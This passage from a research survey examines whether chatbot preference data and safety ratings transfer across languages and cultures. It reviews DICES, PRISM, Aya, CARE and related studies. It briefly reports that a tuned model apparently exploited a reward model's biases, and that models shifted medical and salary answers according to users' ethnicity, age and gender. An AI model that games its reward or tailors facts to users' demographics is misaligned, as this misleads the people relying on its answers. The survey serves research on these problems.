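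|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | +2.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | +7.3 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | +4.7 | +3.8 | +18.6 | +19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | +9.9 | – | +16.0 | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | +11.2 | – | +16.4 | – |

Training on English preference data alone improved the model modestly in the other 22 languages. Replacing four-fifths of that data with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese more than doubled the gain under RLOO, including in the 18 languages with no preference data. The gain in English also rose, from +9.0 to +25.0, although only 10,000 prompts were still in English. Going from five languages to 23 brought no further gain under RLOO on these general prompts, though it did help with summaries. With DPO, the gain grew steadily as languages were added.

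Part of this gain may come from the way Dang and colleagues made the data. They translated English prompts by machine and collected two answers to each. For the 22 languages other than English, one model answered directly in the language, and another answered in English and had its answer translated. A reward model then ranked the two answers, and it ranked the translated one lower 91% of the time. Most of the non-English comparisons therefore trained the model to prefer answers written in the language over answers translated into it. Dang and colleagues partly intended this, because they wanted to steer the model away from translationese. The English comparisons can't teach this preference, because neither answer was a translation. The preference is useful, but it doesn't show what Turkish or Vietnamese people prefer, because none of them rated the answers.

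The test would not have revealed such preferences either. Its makers chose its 200 prompts to avoid references to particular cultures or places, and no human judged the answers. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the original prompts, from ShareGPT users, over-represent Western countries.

### English-trained reward models in 2026

Developers of open models still rely on this kind of transfer. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a reward model built on the multilingual model Qwen3-8B and trained only on English preferences. They applied it to seven European languages plus four with much less data (Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh). They tuned two models, the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM and a 3-billion-parameter version of Aya. They also tested in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which they had left out of the training, for a total of 14 languages.

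Each model wrote 64 responses to every prompt, and the reward model scored them. Zhang and colleagues used the top-scoring response as the preferred one and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one, following an earlier finding in English that this works better than rejecting the lowest-scoring response. They trained each model on these pairs with DPO. The reward model might score every Danish response below every English one, but this does no harm if both responses in a pair are in the same language, because only their order matters.

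On open-ended prompts, with a Qwen model as the judge, the tuned EuroLLM beat the original in all seven main languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The smaller model's win rates ranged from 55.5% to 66.3%. With a second AI judge, both models also beat their originals in most languages, but the smaller model fell below 50% in Danish and English. EuroLLM also improved in the four languages with little data. On tests with fixed answers, such as reading comprehension, the changes were small. EuroLLM gained in ten of 14 comparisons, and the smaller model's scores all stayed within 0.6 points of the original's. SFT on translated data, by contrast, lowered scores in almost every case, by as much as 11.3 points.

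In one side experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that EuroLLM gained less from response pairs written by the Aya model than from its own, even with the same reward model. In another, they scored new responses during training, as Dang and colleagues had done successfully, but EuroLLM's Danish barely improved. They suspect that EuroLLM was amplifying the reward model's biases, which is the kind of exploitation that Wu's overfitting explanation describes. They ran this second experiment in only one language and with fewer responses per prompt, so it doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

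The study extends the evidence for technical transfer to more languages and newer models, but it has the same gap as most of the others. All 14 languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, and no speakers of those languages judged the results. When an AI judge and an English-trained reward model agree that a Maltese reply is better, both may be applying standards learned mostly from English. Such judges and reward models may also be less accurate in some languages than in others, which is a separate problem.

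### When a computer can check the answer

Some training needs no raters, so nobody's preferences have to transfer between languages. For example, a program can check the answer to a logic puzzle in any language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters on such puzzles, in each of 11 languages separately and then in all 11 together. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training strengthens the attempts that score better than the rest.

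The study compares "native" and "English" rewards, named for the language in which the model is rewarded for writing out its reasoning. The names don't refer to native speakers or to the language of any ratings. A correct answer earned the main reward, plus a bonus of up to half that amount for reasoning in the required language. This was the language of the prompt, such as Bengali, in the native condition and English in the other.

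Reasoning in English gave better results, but by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or Chinese. The skills transferred widely. Training on Spanish puzzles improved scores on French ones by 24.6 points, almost as much as training on French (25.6). Transfer to Swahili was weaker. Training on English puzzles raised Swahili scores by 17.3 points, compared with 32.2 from training on Swahili puzzles.

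Some models also got worse at tasks outside the training data, even though the reward was objective. After training in a single language, Qwen3-4B improved slightly on easy mathematics, but its accuracy on hard mathematics fell by an average of 15.7 points in the training language and 20.7 points in other languages. Training on English prompts mostly prevented such losses. Training the already post-trained Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu also caused severe drops on puzzles with English content, but training them on the other nine languages did not. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once and used the same settings throughout, so more careful tuning might avoid some of these failures. The training involved no raters, so raters can't have caused the failures. A chat model that gets worse in one language after preference tuning in another may have the same kind of problem.

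## DICES and PRISM: people from different countries judging English conversations

To learn whether people in different countries want the same things from a chatbot, researchers can show them the same conversations and compare their judgments. Several teams have done this entirely in English, so translation can't explain disagreements between raters. However, only people who read English well can take part.

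### Rating the same replies in India and the United States

Google used only American workers to collect safety ratings for its chatbot LaMDA, and left open whether the results would hold elsewhere. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) took conversations from that material in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. They had far more raters judge the chatbot's last reply than the three to five per item in most datasets.

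DICES has two parts. For DICES-990, 93 people in India and 80 in the United States rated 990 conversations. Each person rated only some of them, so each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 Americans, recruited to balance race and age, each rated all 350 conversations. Raters answered 24 questions per conversation in DICES-990 and 16 in DICES-350, covering harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the reply counted as unsafe for that rater.

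An earlier paper, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), covers 990 such conversations and the same total of 173 raters. The raters worked in two rounds, four months apart, with 40 people judging each conversation in each round. For about a quarter of the conversations, the vote was close to even, with between 15 and 25 people on each side. With only three raters, the majority verdict on one of those conversations would have depended largely on which three they were.

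The researchers also measured the distance between two raters' answers about a conversation, where 0 means identical answers. The average distance was 0.030 between two Americans and 0.064 between two Indians, or about one differing answer in 24 for the Americans and a little over two in 24 for the Indians. The average across all pairs, including mixed-country pairs, was 0.047, so two Indians disagreed more on average than two people picked from the whole pool.

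How raters were recruited may have mattered as much as their country. Raters came from two pools, and Indians in the first differed from each other about as much (0.045) as Americans in the second (0.043), while Indians in the second differed much more (0.082). However, the second pool had only 12 people per country, and the overall difference between pools was not statistically significant.

Some raters also disagreed with themselves. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes are trivial when an average rater gave about 10,000 answers per round, but 3,199 is a substantial number. This kind of inconsistency accounts for part of any difference between two groups of raters.

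For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues also compared ordinary raters with Google's safety experts. The expert label and the crowd's majority verdict differed for 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the crowd considered it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A company that replaced its experts with ordinary Americans would get a much more lenient safety test, even without raters from other countries.

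The team removed 13 raters from the larger set and 19 from the smaller one for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Removing them was sensible, but a rater who saw no harm in any of the 350 conversations would look much like one who hadn't read them.

### Nigerian and Indian volunteers recheck an English dataset

*DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) collected new labels for part of DiaSafety, a set of short English exchanges that native English speakers had helped to label as safe or unsafe. Each exchange has one message and one reply. Three unpaid volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled the 1,095 test exchanges and gave a reason for each label. The guidelines defined a reply as unsafe if it was toxic, agreed with something toxic, or gave advice that should come from a professional such as a doctor.

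The new raters were far stricter. In the new version, 88% of the replies were labelled unsafe, compared with 46% in the original. For replies about groups such as races or religions, the share rose from 44% to 99%. In one exchange, someone asked whether steroids were necessary for a type of pneumonia. The chatbot said it was unsure, then warned that the person's blood pressure would "skyrocket" without them. Raters from both countries tended to object to guesses like this, even when the chatbot had expressed doubt or sympathy.

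Culture is only one possible reason for the gap. The new combined label was "unsafe" if at least three of the six raters chose it, so a tie counted as unsafe. Software had produced the original labels in two of the five categories, which contain half the exchanges, and people had checked only 200 examples. One of those two categories is unauthorised professional advice, where the old and new labels differed most (56% of the time), so much of that difference is between human labels and a classifier's output. The volunteers had also been trained individually. To separate culture from procedure, Ajayi and colleagues would have needed British or American volunteers to do the same task under the same conditions.

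Agreement within each country was also modest. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the three Indians scored 0.42, the three Nigerians 0.19, and all six together 0.32. If nationality were the main source of disagreement, the six should have agreed less than either group of three, but they agreed more than the three Nigerians did. With so few people, one unusually strict volunteer could change a country's result. Four of the six were also living outside the country of their birth.

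When Ajayi and colleagues took the majority verdict in each country, the Nigerian and Indian labels had a correlation of 0.50 with each other. Their correlations with the original labels were only 0.33 for Nigeria and 0.22 for India. This could be because Nigerians and Indians shared standards that the original raters did not, or because both groups received the same training.

They also had GPT-4o label the exchanges. By one common measure of accuracy, its labels matched the original ones best, scoring 0.71 against 0.67 for the Nigerian labels and 0.60 for the Indian ones. But its correlation with the original labels (0.43) was almost the same as with the Nigerian ones (0.42). The results give little reason to think GPT-4o's standards were closer to the original raters' than to the Nigerian raters'.

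### Differences between countries and within them

Raters in two countries will always differ somewhat, just as two groups of Americans would. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing whether a group has a shared view by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders.

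They applied this to the 104 Americans who remained in DICES-350 and to D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were. The table gives some of the results. In both agreement columns, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Group | Task | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men, US | Chatbot safety | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
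| Latina women, US | Chatbot safety | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Asian women, US | Chatbot safety | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Offensive posts | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | Offensive posts | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | Offensive posts | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| India and its neighbours | Offensive posts | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| China and its neighbours | Offensive posts | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

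The highest ratio for a region, 1.36, is only a little above the 1.26 for White American men. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the differences between world regions appear to be about as large as those between groups of Americans. They are also small next to individual disagreement. Agreement was 0.143 among North Americans and 0.110 between North Americans and the rest of the world, so most of the disagreement was also present among North Americans. In the two Asian regions, people did not agree with each other significantly more than with outsiders. A developer who hired three people from India could not assume that they represented Indians in general.

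A larger reanalysis came to a similar conclusion. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and some link to a country. Only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified, including DICES-990, D3 and PRISM. The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, then fitted a statistical model that separates how severe each item is from how strict each rater is.

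On average, a rater's cultural zone accounted for only 5.1% of the variation in strictness between raters. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity accounted for 5.3%. In six of the datasets, the zone still improved predictions after allowing for demographics, so it is not just a stand-in for them.

This average could understate the importance of culture, because two people can be equally strict overall but object to different things. A rater in Cairo might object to a joke about religion, and one in Chicago to a joke about race. Saakyan and colleagues also looked at individual items. They estimate that about 10% are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters chosen without regard to culture would probably label them safe, although people in one part of the cultural map consider them unsafe. This number is more useful than the average to a company deciding what to test before a launch.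 Hiring more raters from the same place would not reveal those items. Language models could not reliably imitate raters from different cultures, but models trained for the purpose could help identify items on which cultures were likely to disagree.

### PRISM: a survey linked to every score

Safety ratings show little about what people like. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected preferences on almost any subject. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research site Prolific in late 2023. Each person first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chatbot. Of these, 1,396 then held a total of 8,011 live conversations with 21 models. An anonymous ID links each person's preference scores to their survey answers.

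Suppose a PRISM participant writes that her cousin has asked to borrow money. Up to four models each reply in 50 words or fewer, and she rates every reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The site records each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which she does not see. The model she rated highest continues the conversation, offering two versions of each later reply. Unlike OpenAssistant's rankers, she has no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so her scores should reflect her own taste more closely.

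Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to choose topics for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. This produced many discussions of subjects on which people are likely to disagree, such as abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

PRISM's survey asked participants how important various qualities were in a chatbot. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Matching the participant's own values averaged only 54, and the answers varied widely. People from anywhere may reward a correct answer about train times, but only some want a chatbot that shares their outlook.

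### Does identity predict what people ask about?

In the first of three studies, Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages by topic. It placed 70% of them in 22 groups, such as recipes, job searches and climate change, and left the rest unsorted. The team then tested whether a person's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted the topic, after allowing for the type of conversation.

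Only 11% of these relationships were statistically significant. The test was strict enough that chance alone would produce about 1%, so identity has some influence. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. But most topics attracted a mixture of people. Among small clusters of similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. One cluster of people asking whether God exists had seven religious and seven non-religious members.

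The 11% figure depends partly on sample size. Some groups had few people, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, and the other 89% does not show that identity had no effect. The invitation to discuss something controversial also strongly influenced what people chose to discuss. Without any prompting, they might have chosen more varied or everyday subjects.

### Rankings that change with the sample

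In the next study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat another in the opening round of a conversation. To reduce the influence of topic, they used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type.

PRISM's ranking of models depended on which participants' scores counted. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa, and palm-2 dropped four places in the United States. The ranking also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b did very well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while claude-2 did the opposite. These models are long outdated, but a developer today could still have to choose whose ranking to trust.

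It is hard to say how much of this is due to region. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and found that the results were noisy, with the top ten models nearly tied. The regional samples were probably not much larger than 100, since the UK and the US each supplied at least 300 participants, leaving at most 900 for the rest of the world, divided among several regions. When many models have similar scores, a small difference in score can also move a model seven places. Large shifts stand out, but with 21 models and several regions, a few will appear by chance.

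Differences in how groups rank the models can also come from the topics they choose. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject on which GPT-4 might do badly. GPT-4 would then rank lower among men even if women would have scored those answers the same way. Balancing the conversation types doesn't remove this problem, because two people can choose very different controversial subjects. The average participant also rated only 14 of the 21 models.

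People who opened with nearly identical messages still disagreed about the replies, which is some evidence that tastes differ even when the subject is the same. Longer replies and those ending in a question scored higher. Refusals lowered the score, as did, to a lesser extent, phrases in which the model described itself as an AI without opinions. Together, these stylistic features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Community Alignment later found that PRISM's candidate responses were often too alike to reveal differences in people's values.

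### Whose votes choose the model?

In the last of the three studies, Kirk and colleagues tested what happens if a small group chooses one model for everyone. They drew groups from the US sample, assigned each group the model its members scored highest on average, and measured how satisfied other participants were with that model. The groups were either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random, or 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues did the same with the UK sample.

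Small groups more often picked a model that other people liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to make choices that left people outside it less satisfied. For example, results for the US sample as a whole were worse when only men voted than when a representative group of the same size voted.

An all-White group of voters made choices that were slightly better for the US sample as a whole than a representative group's choices, but worse for people who weren't White. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would have concluded that the all-White group was the better panel. The earlier example of a reward model trained on two groups has the same problem, because the majority's preference decides the result.

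Finally, even the most popular model was usually not the first choice. When it was among the opening replies, US participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four replies. A model can write a good answer about a job interview and a poor one about euthanasia, so the same person might prefer it in one conversation and not in the next. The other 55% is therefore not the share of Americans whose values differ from the rest.

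The study also compared people within one country at a time. Its results support choosing a representative panel in the United States. A panel of Americans probably represents Kenyans no better than a panel of American men represents American women, but the study did not test this. Such a test would need a group from each country large enough both to vote and to be measured, and PRISM has groups that large only for the UK and the US.

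### Do models change factual answers to suit the user?

PRISM records what people wrote as well as what they liked, so other researchers can use it to see how models respond to different users. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, put each PRISM conversation before the same set of questions, whose answers should not depend on who is asking. For example, a model might see a conversation about immigration and then be asked whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor.

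The researchers tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion, both older than the models in use now. They asked at least 100 questions in each of five areas: medical advice, US law, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. Nearly all required a "yes" or "no", and the salary questions required a number. For each question, they checked whether the answers differed significantly between groups of users.

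In some areas, the models' answers to more than half the questions differed between Black and White users, or between women and men. The region where a user was born or lived also affected the answers to half or more of the questions in some areas. Both models were more likely to tell non-White users to seek medical help for the same symptoms, except users of mixed ethnicity, who were less likely to get this advice. Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor, and they received lower salary recommendations for the same qualifications.

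Most of these differences were small. The largest gap in recommended salaries was just over $400 a year. For the yes-or-no questions, the average shifts by gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 or less on the study's logarithmic scale. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. Each question was asked after about 8,000 conversations, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The team also chose the versions of the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the models would probably change their answers less often on ordinary questions. Still, a small bias affects many people if a health service uses the same model for every patient.

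The title attributes the changes to how people talk, but the experiment can't separate that from what they talked about. Kearney and colleagues accounted for the type of conversation (unguided, about values or about controversy) but not its topic. For example, Kirk and colleagues had found that women talk more about gender issues, and a model that has just discussed gender may answer a political question differently regardless of who wrote the message. Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that some users may also have stated their age or religion outright. To test wording alone, researchers could compare conversations that began with almost the same request, or ask people in several countries to make the same request in their own words.

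Ethnicity and country are also hard to separate in PRISM, because most of its Black participants are from Africa and most of its African participants are Black. A difference between Black and White users in these results may therefore be partly a difference between Nigerians or South Africans and Europeans, and it may not describe how the models treat Black Americans.

### What English can't show about other languages

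This work shows that people from different countries judge some English replies differently, and that raters from one country will miss certain objections. A company that offers an English chatbot in Lagos or Mumbai can apply these findings directly. The evidence is much weaker for people in those cities who would use a chatbot in Yoruba or Marathi.

Neither dataset includes people who don't speak English. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants are all English-speaking online workers and skew White, Western and educated. DICES had 93 raters in India, where most people don't speak English. People who rate English chats for money may watch more American television and use more American software than their neighbours, so these datasets could make countries look more alike than they are.

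Reading in a second language could have the opposite effect. A rater who misses a sarcastic tone may call a harmless reply offensive, and the result would look like a cultural difference. Such misreadings could also make people within a country seem more divided, which might explain some of the disagreement among the Indian raters in DICES. PRISM's survey asked about English proficiency, so researchers could at least check whether less fluent participants gave different scores from more fluent ones in the same country.

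The language also limits the replies themselves. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 people, three from each of eight countries, 48 short exchanges with five possible replies each. The replies said much the same thing in different styles. After someone asks about a failed exam, for example, the reply might be boastful, neutral or humble. Each person chose the reply that best suited their own norms. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 then predicted an acceptable choice 64% of the time for the United States and the Netherlands, 52% for Japan and 49% for India. These scores are only a rough guide, because the range of acceptable replies was wider when a country's three raters disagreed, which made a correct prediction easier.

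Havaldar and colleagues kept everything in English because many people around the world use chatbots in English and because the researchers could check the wording themselves. But Japanese speakers show respect partly through honorific forms that English doesn't have. A Japanese participant could choose the humblest of five English replies without having seen anything she would say to her boss. Her choice is evidence of which English reply suits her, but not of whether the model's Japanese is polite.

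Bilingual raters could help separate these effects. If the same people judged an exchange in English and a carefully matched version in Japanese, any consistent change in their scores would have to come from the language or the wording. Comparing their Japanese scores with those of Japanese speakers who know no English would show how much the bilingual raters differ from that group.

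## Aya and CARE: instructions and judgments from native speakers

The people who rated conversations for DICES and PRISM came from many countries but all worked in English. Two other projects let people use their own languages. For *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote prompts and answers. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese judged models' answers to questions about culture. Collecting such data takes far more work than machine-translating English data. Whether it is worth the work depends on what a model learns from it that it could not learn from a translation.

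### Who wrote Aya

The research arm of the AI company Cohere ran Aya for about a year and collected 204,114 prompt-answer pairs. Only 2% are in English. Asian languages account for 58.8% of the contributions and African languages for 27.4%, whereas OpenAssistant's first release had nothing in any language native to sub-Saharan Africa. The sign-up process may have helped Aya reach speakers of these languages. Contributors first had to log in through Discord, where OpenAssistant's community also met, but the team added Google accounts after learning that Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries. About 46% of users worked on a phone.

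2,997 people from 119 countries registered, with the most (346) from India. About 68% were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. Many registrants probably wrote nothing that reached the final dataset, because each language had only 24.75 contributors on average. That comes to about 1,600 people across 65 languages, or fewer if some wrote in more than one.

Contributors could write a new pair, edit an existing one or rate one. The total includes 138,844 new pairs and 43,641 edited versions of new pairs, so some exchanges appear twice. The remaining 21,629 are corrected examples from older datasets, including 7,757 machine translations that may still contain translationese. Reviewers approved about 81% of the new pairs they rated, compared with about 50% for xP3, an older multilingual collection built from templates.

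Almost every entry in Aya is a single prompt and answer. In one Malay entry, the question is what nasi lemak is, and the answer is a paragraph about rice cooked in coconut milk. OpenAssistant's conversations often continue with a follow-up question, but Aya's end after the first answer, so a model can't learn from them how a Malay speaker might object to an answer or ask for a clearer one. Aya also has no rankings of alternative answers, so it is suitable for supervised fine-tuning but not for preference tuning.

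The number of pairs per language ranges from 79 in Kurdish to 14,597 in Malagasy, which is spoken in Madagascar. There were no quotas, so the counts depend on volunteers' enthusiasm and circumstances. A group of 35 people made a strong start in Burmese but withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, no more than five people wrote everything, and Zulu and Sindhi had only one writer each. With so few writers, personal habits can look like features of a language. Yoruba, for example, has a pronoun that can refer to several people or show respect to one, and the project let contributors decide how formal to be. Singh and colleagues also warn that the French data may contain a lot about the history and food of France but little about Senegal, Togo or Quebec.

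The team's preferences also shaped the answers. Halfway through, the team introduced a quality score for contributors and urged them to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Edited answers were 25% longer on average than the originals. If a model trained on Aya gives long answers in Yoruba, that may reflect the scoring system more than how Yoruba speakers like to explain things.

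The human-written pairs are also a tiny part of the wider Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples. Nearly all of these are machine translations or older datasets that the team turned into prompts and answers with templates. *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a chat model trained on this material, lists 18.9 million template-based examples in the training mix, more than 90 times the size of the human dataset. Developers can give the human pairs extra weight, but a model trained on Aya wasn't necessarily trained mostly on what native speakers wrote.

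### How much training data deals with culture?

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much cultural content appears in a model's training data at each stage of training. They also work at Cohere, and they used the company's Command A model to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. The tags covered cultural facts, values, social behaviour, stereotypes, more general cultural references, and no cultural content. The table shows seven of the datasets.

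| Dataset | Use | Examples tagged | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web text | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya (new pairs only) | SFT | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference research | 8,010 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Record of real chatbot use | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

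Sahu and colleagues conclude that training works like a funnel, with plenty of cultural content in the web text and much less in the later stages. The gap between Aya and OpenThoughts is too large to be an artifact of tagging. But the comparison with web text probably exaggerates the decline, because the model tagged whole web documents but only the prompts from the later datasets. A long article is much more likely to mention a local festival than a one-line question is. The web sample also included up to 10,000 documents for each language other than English, so almost nine-tenths of it was not in English.

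Developers' interest in mathematics and code explains some of the decline. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci examples and 89% of OpenThoughts, and very little of it involves culture. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as the web text but kept its own cultural share within each subject, its overall cultural share would rise from 12% to about 26%. The large remaining gap could come from the mix of languages, the difference between documents and prompts, or a real shortage of cultural examples.

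The funnel doesn't narrow at every step either. The paper describes UltraFeedback as less cultural than Dolci, although a higher share of UltraFeedback's examples are cultural. UltraFeedback does have fewer cultural examples in total, because it is a much smaller dataset. Its cultural share is also lower than Dolci's in seven of the 11 subject areas, including the humanities (36% against 49%). Its overall share is higher mainly because it contains so little mathematics.

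The tags are uncertain. Three people checked a sample in each of seven languages or scripts, and their agreement on the type of culture ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the model and the human majority ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. Deciding whether a prompt involves culture may be easier than choosing among seven labels, so the percentages could be more reliable than these scores suggest. People agreed much more on which place a text was about.

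The model also seems to have defined "cultural" broadly. It tagged 95% of translation requests as cultural, despite an instruction not to count a mere reference to a language. One example is a request for a Brazilian Portuguese translation of a fantasy title about a knight and a "Crescent King". When Guo and colleagues filtered Aya by hand to build CARE, they kept only 27% of the Chinese pairs, 18% of the Japanese and 3% of the Arabic. They were looking for questions specific to a culture, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the 68% figure doesn't measure how much of Aya could teach a model local customs.

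Reading only the prompts creates the opposite problem. Sahu and colleagues assume that a good answer will involve culture if the prompt does. But a message about a cousin who wants to borrow money may name no country or custom and still call for different advice in Dakar and Denver. A tagger could easily mark that message as having no cultural content.

To test whether adding languages adds cultural content, the researchers added them to each dataset one at a time, starting with English and then going from largest to smallest. The number of different places in the cultural examples kept growing, while the share of examples that were cultural levelled off. The method itself produces part of this pattern, because a count of different places can never fall, and each new language makes up a smaller part of the total and so has less effect on the overall share. The language counts are also unreliable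 because a program identified the languages. It found 109 in Aya, whose contributors wrote in 65.

Adding more languages does not give equal coverage to all the places that share a language. In Spanish web text, Spain accounts for 32% of the cultural examples that mention a place, while Mexico, which has far more Spanish speakers, accounts for 13%.

Extra training on cultural examples did little to help Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters, which suggests that a shortage of such examples isn't the whole problem. After training on the cultural examples from a multilingual version of Dolci, its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on a test of social norms, fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and fell by 5.0 in mathematics. In a second experiment, the researchers kept all the examples and added each one's tags to its text. Compared with training on the same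 data without tags, this raised the social norms score by 8.0 points but lowered the knowledge score by 1.0. The tags gave the subject, task, place and language as well as a cultural label, so the cultural label may not have caused the improvement. The multilingual examples were machine translations of English prompts, so neither experiment tested native data.

### Does language skill bring cultural fit?

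Sahu and colleagues cite *Multilingual != Multicultural* as evidence that a model's skill in a language does not correlate with how well it fits the culture. That 2025 study's results are more mixed. It covers three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese.

Asking a model for its own opinion tends to produce polite agreement, so the researchers asked it to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, such as abortion, and to write their replies. GPT-3.5 then classified each reply as for or against. For each country, the researchers checked whether topics with more support in the imaginary surveys also had more support among real people in the World Values Survey.

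Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the local culture better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was clearly positive only in English and was negative in Dutch. The Portuguese estimate was almost as large as the English one (0.089 against 0.11) but was not statistically significant. With only three models in each family, one unusual model could change any of these results. The best match with any population was a correlation of only about 0.4.

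A model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did. When the researchers asked about the same topics in different ways, the models' answers varied more than answers from repeated samples of real people. This inconsistency limits how closely a model can match the opinions of any culture, whether Danish or Brazilian.

The study also compared each model's answers with American opinion. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to people in the Netherlands. In Danish, three of the six were closer to Americans than to Danes, but none showed this bias in Portuguese. A model that writes good Dutch therefore may not reflect Dutch opinion. These models are now old, and a better test would include more models, but the result gives developers a reason to measure cultural fit separately from language ability.

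### Native speakers judge the answers

Guo and colleagues built CARE to improve that fit. They took suitable questions from Aya and five other datasets, but found few about social norms or everyday life, so they asked native speakers who had lived abroad to write more, using social media posts about culture shock for ideas. One of their questions asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. The dataset has 3,490 questions: 1,718 in Chinese, 910 in Japanese and 862 in Arabic. More than a third are about other cultures, such as those of Germany or the United States.

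Nine models answered the questions. Native speakers ranked the answers and scored them from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. They judged 31,700 responses, including the human-written answers. Only nine people did the main rating: two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese. Another nine (four Chinese, one Arab and four Japanese) each rated 75 questions a second time. Agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.92.

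That agreement shows that the raters were consistent, but not that they represented hundreds of millions of people. They also agreed partly because Guo and colleagues left out divisive subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified. The nine models ranged from GPT-4o to one with 7 billion parameters, so some answers must have been easy to tell apart.

Many of the scores also probably reflect accuracy rather than taste. Native speakers said they knew the answers to every Chinese question about everyday life without looking them up, but to only 17% of the Japanese questions about specific cultural items. A rater who has to look up the answer is checking facts, and would probably give the same score as a well-informed foreigner.

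The researchers paired the best and worst answers to each question and used the pairs to train four small models with DPO. They tested each model on 150 new questions per culture, in the local language. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written ones.

| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arabic, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
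| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

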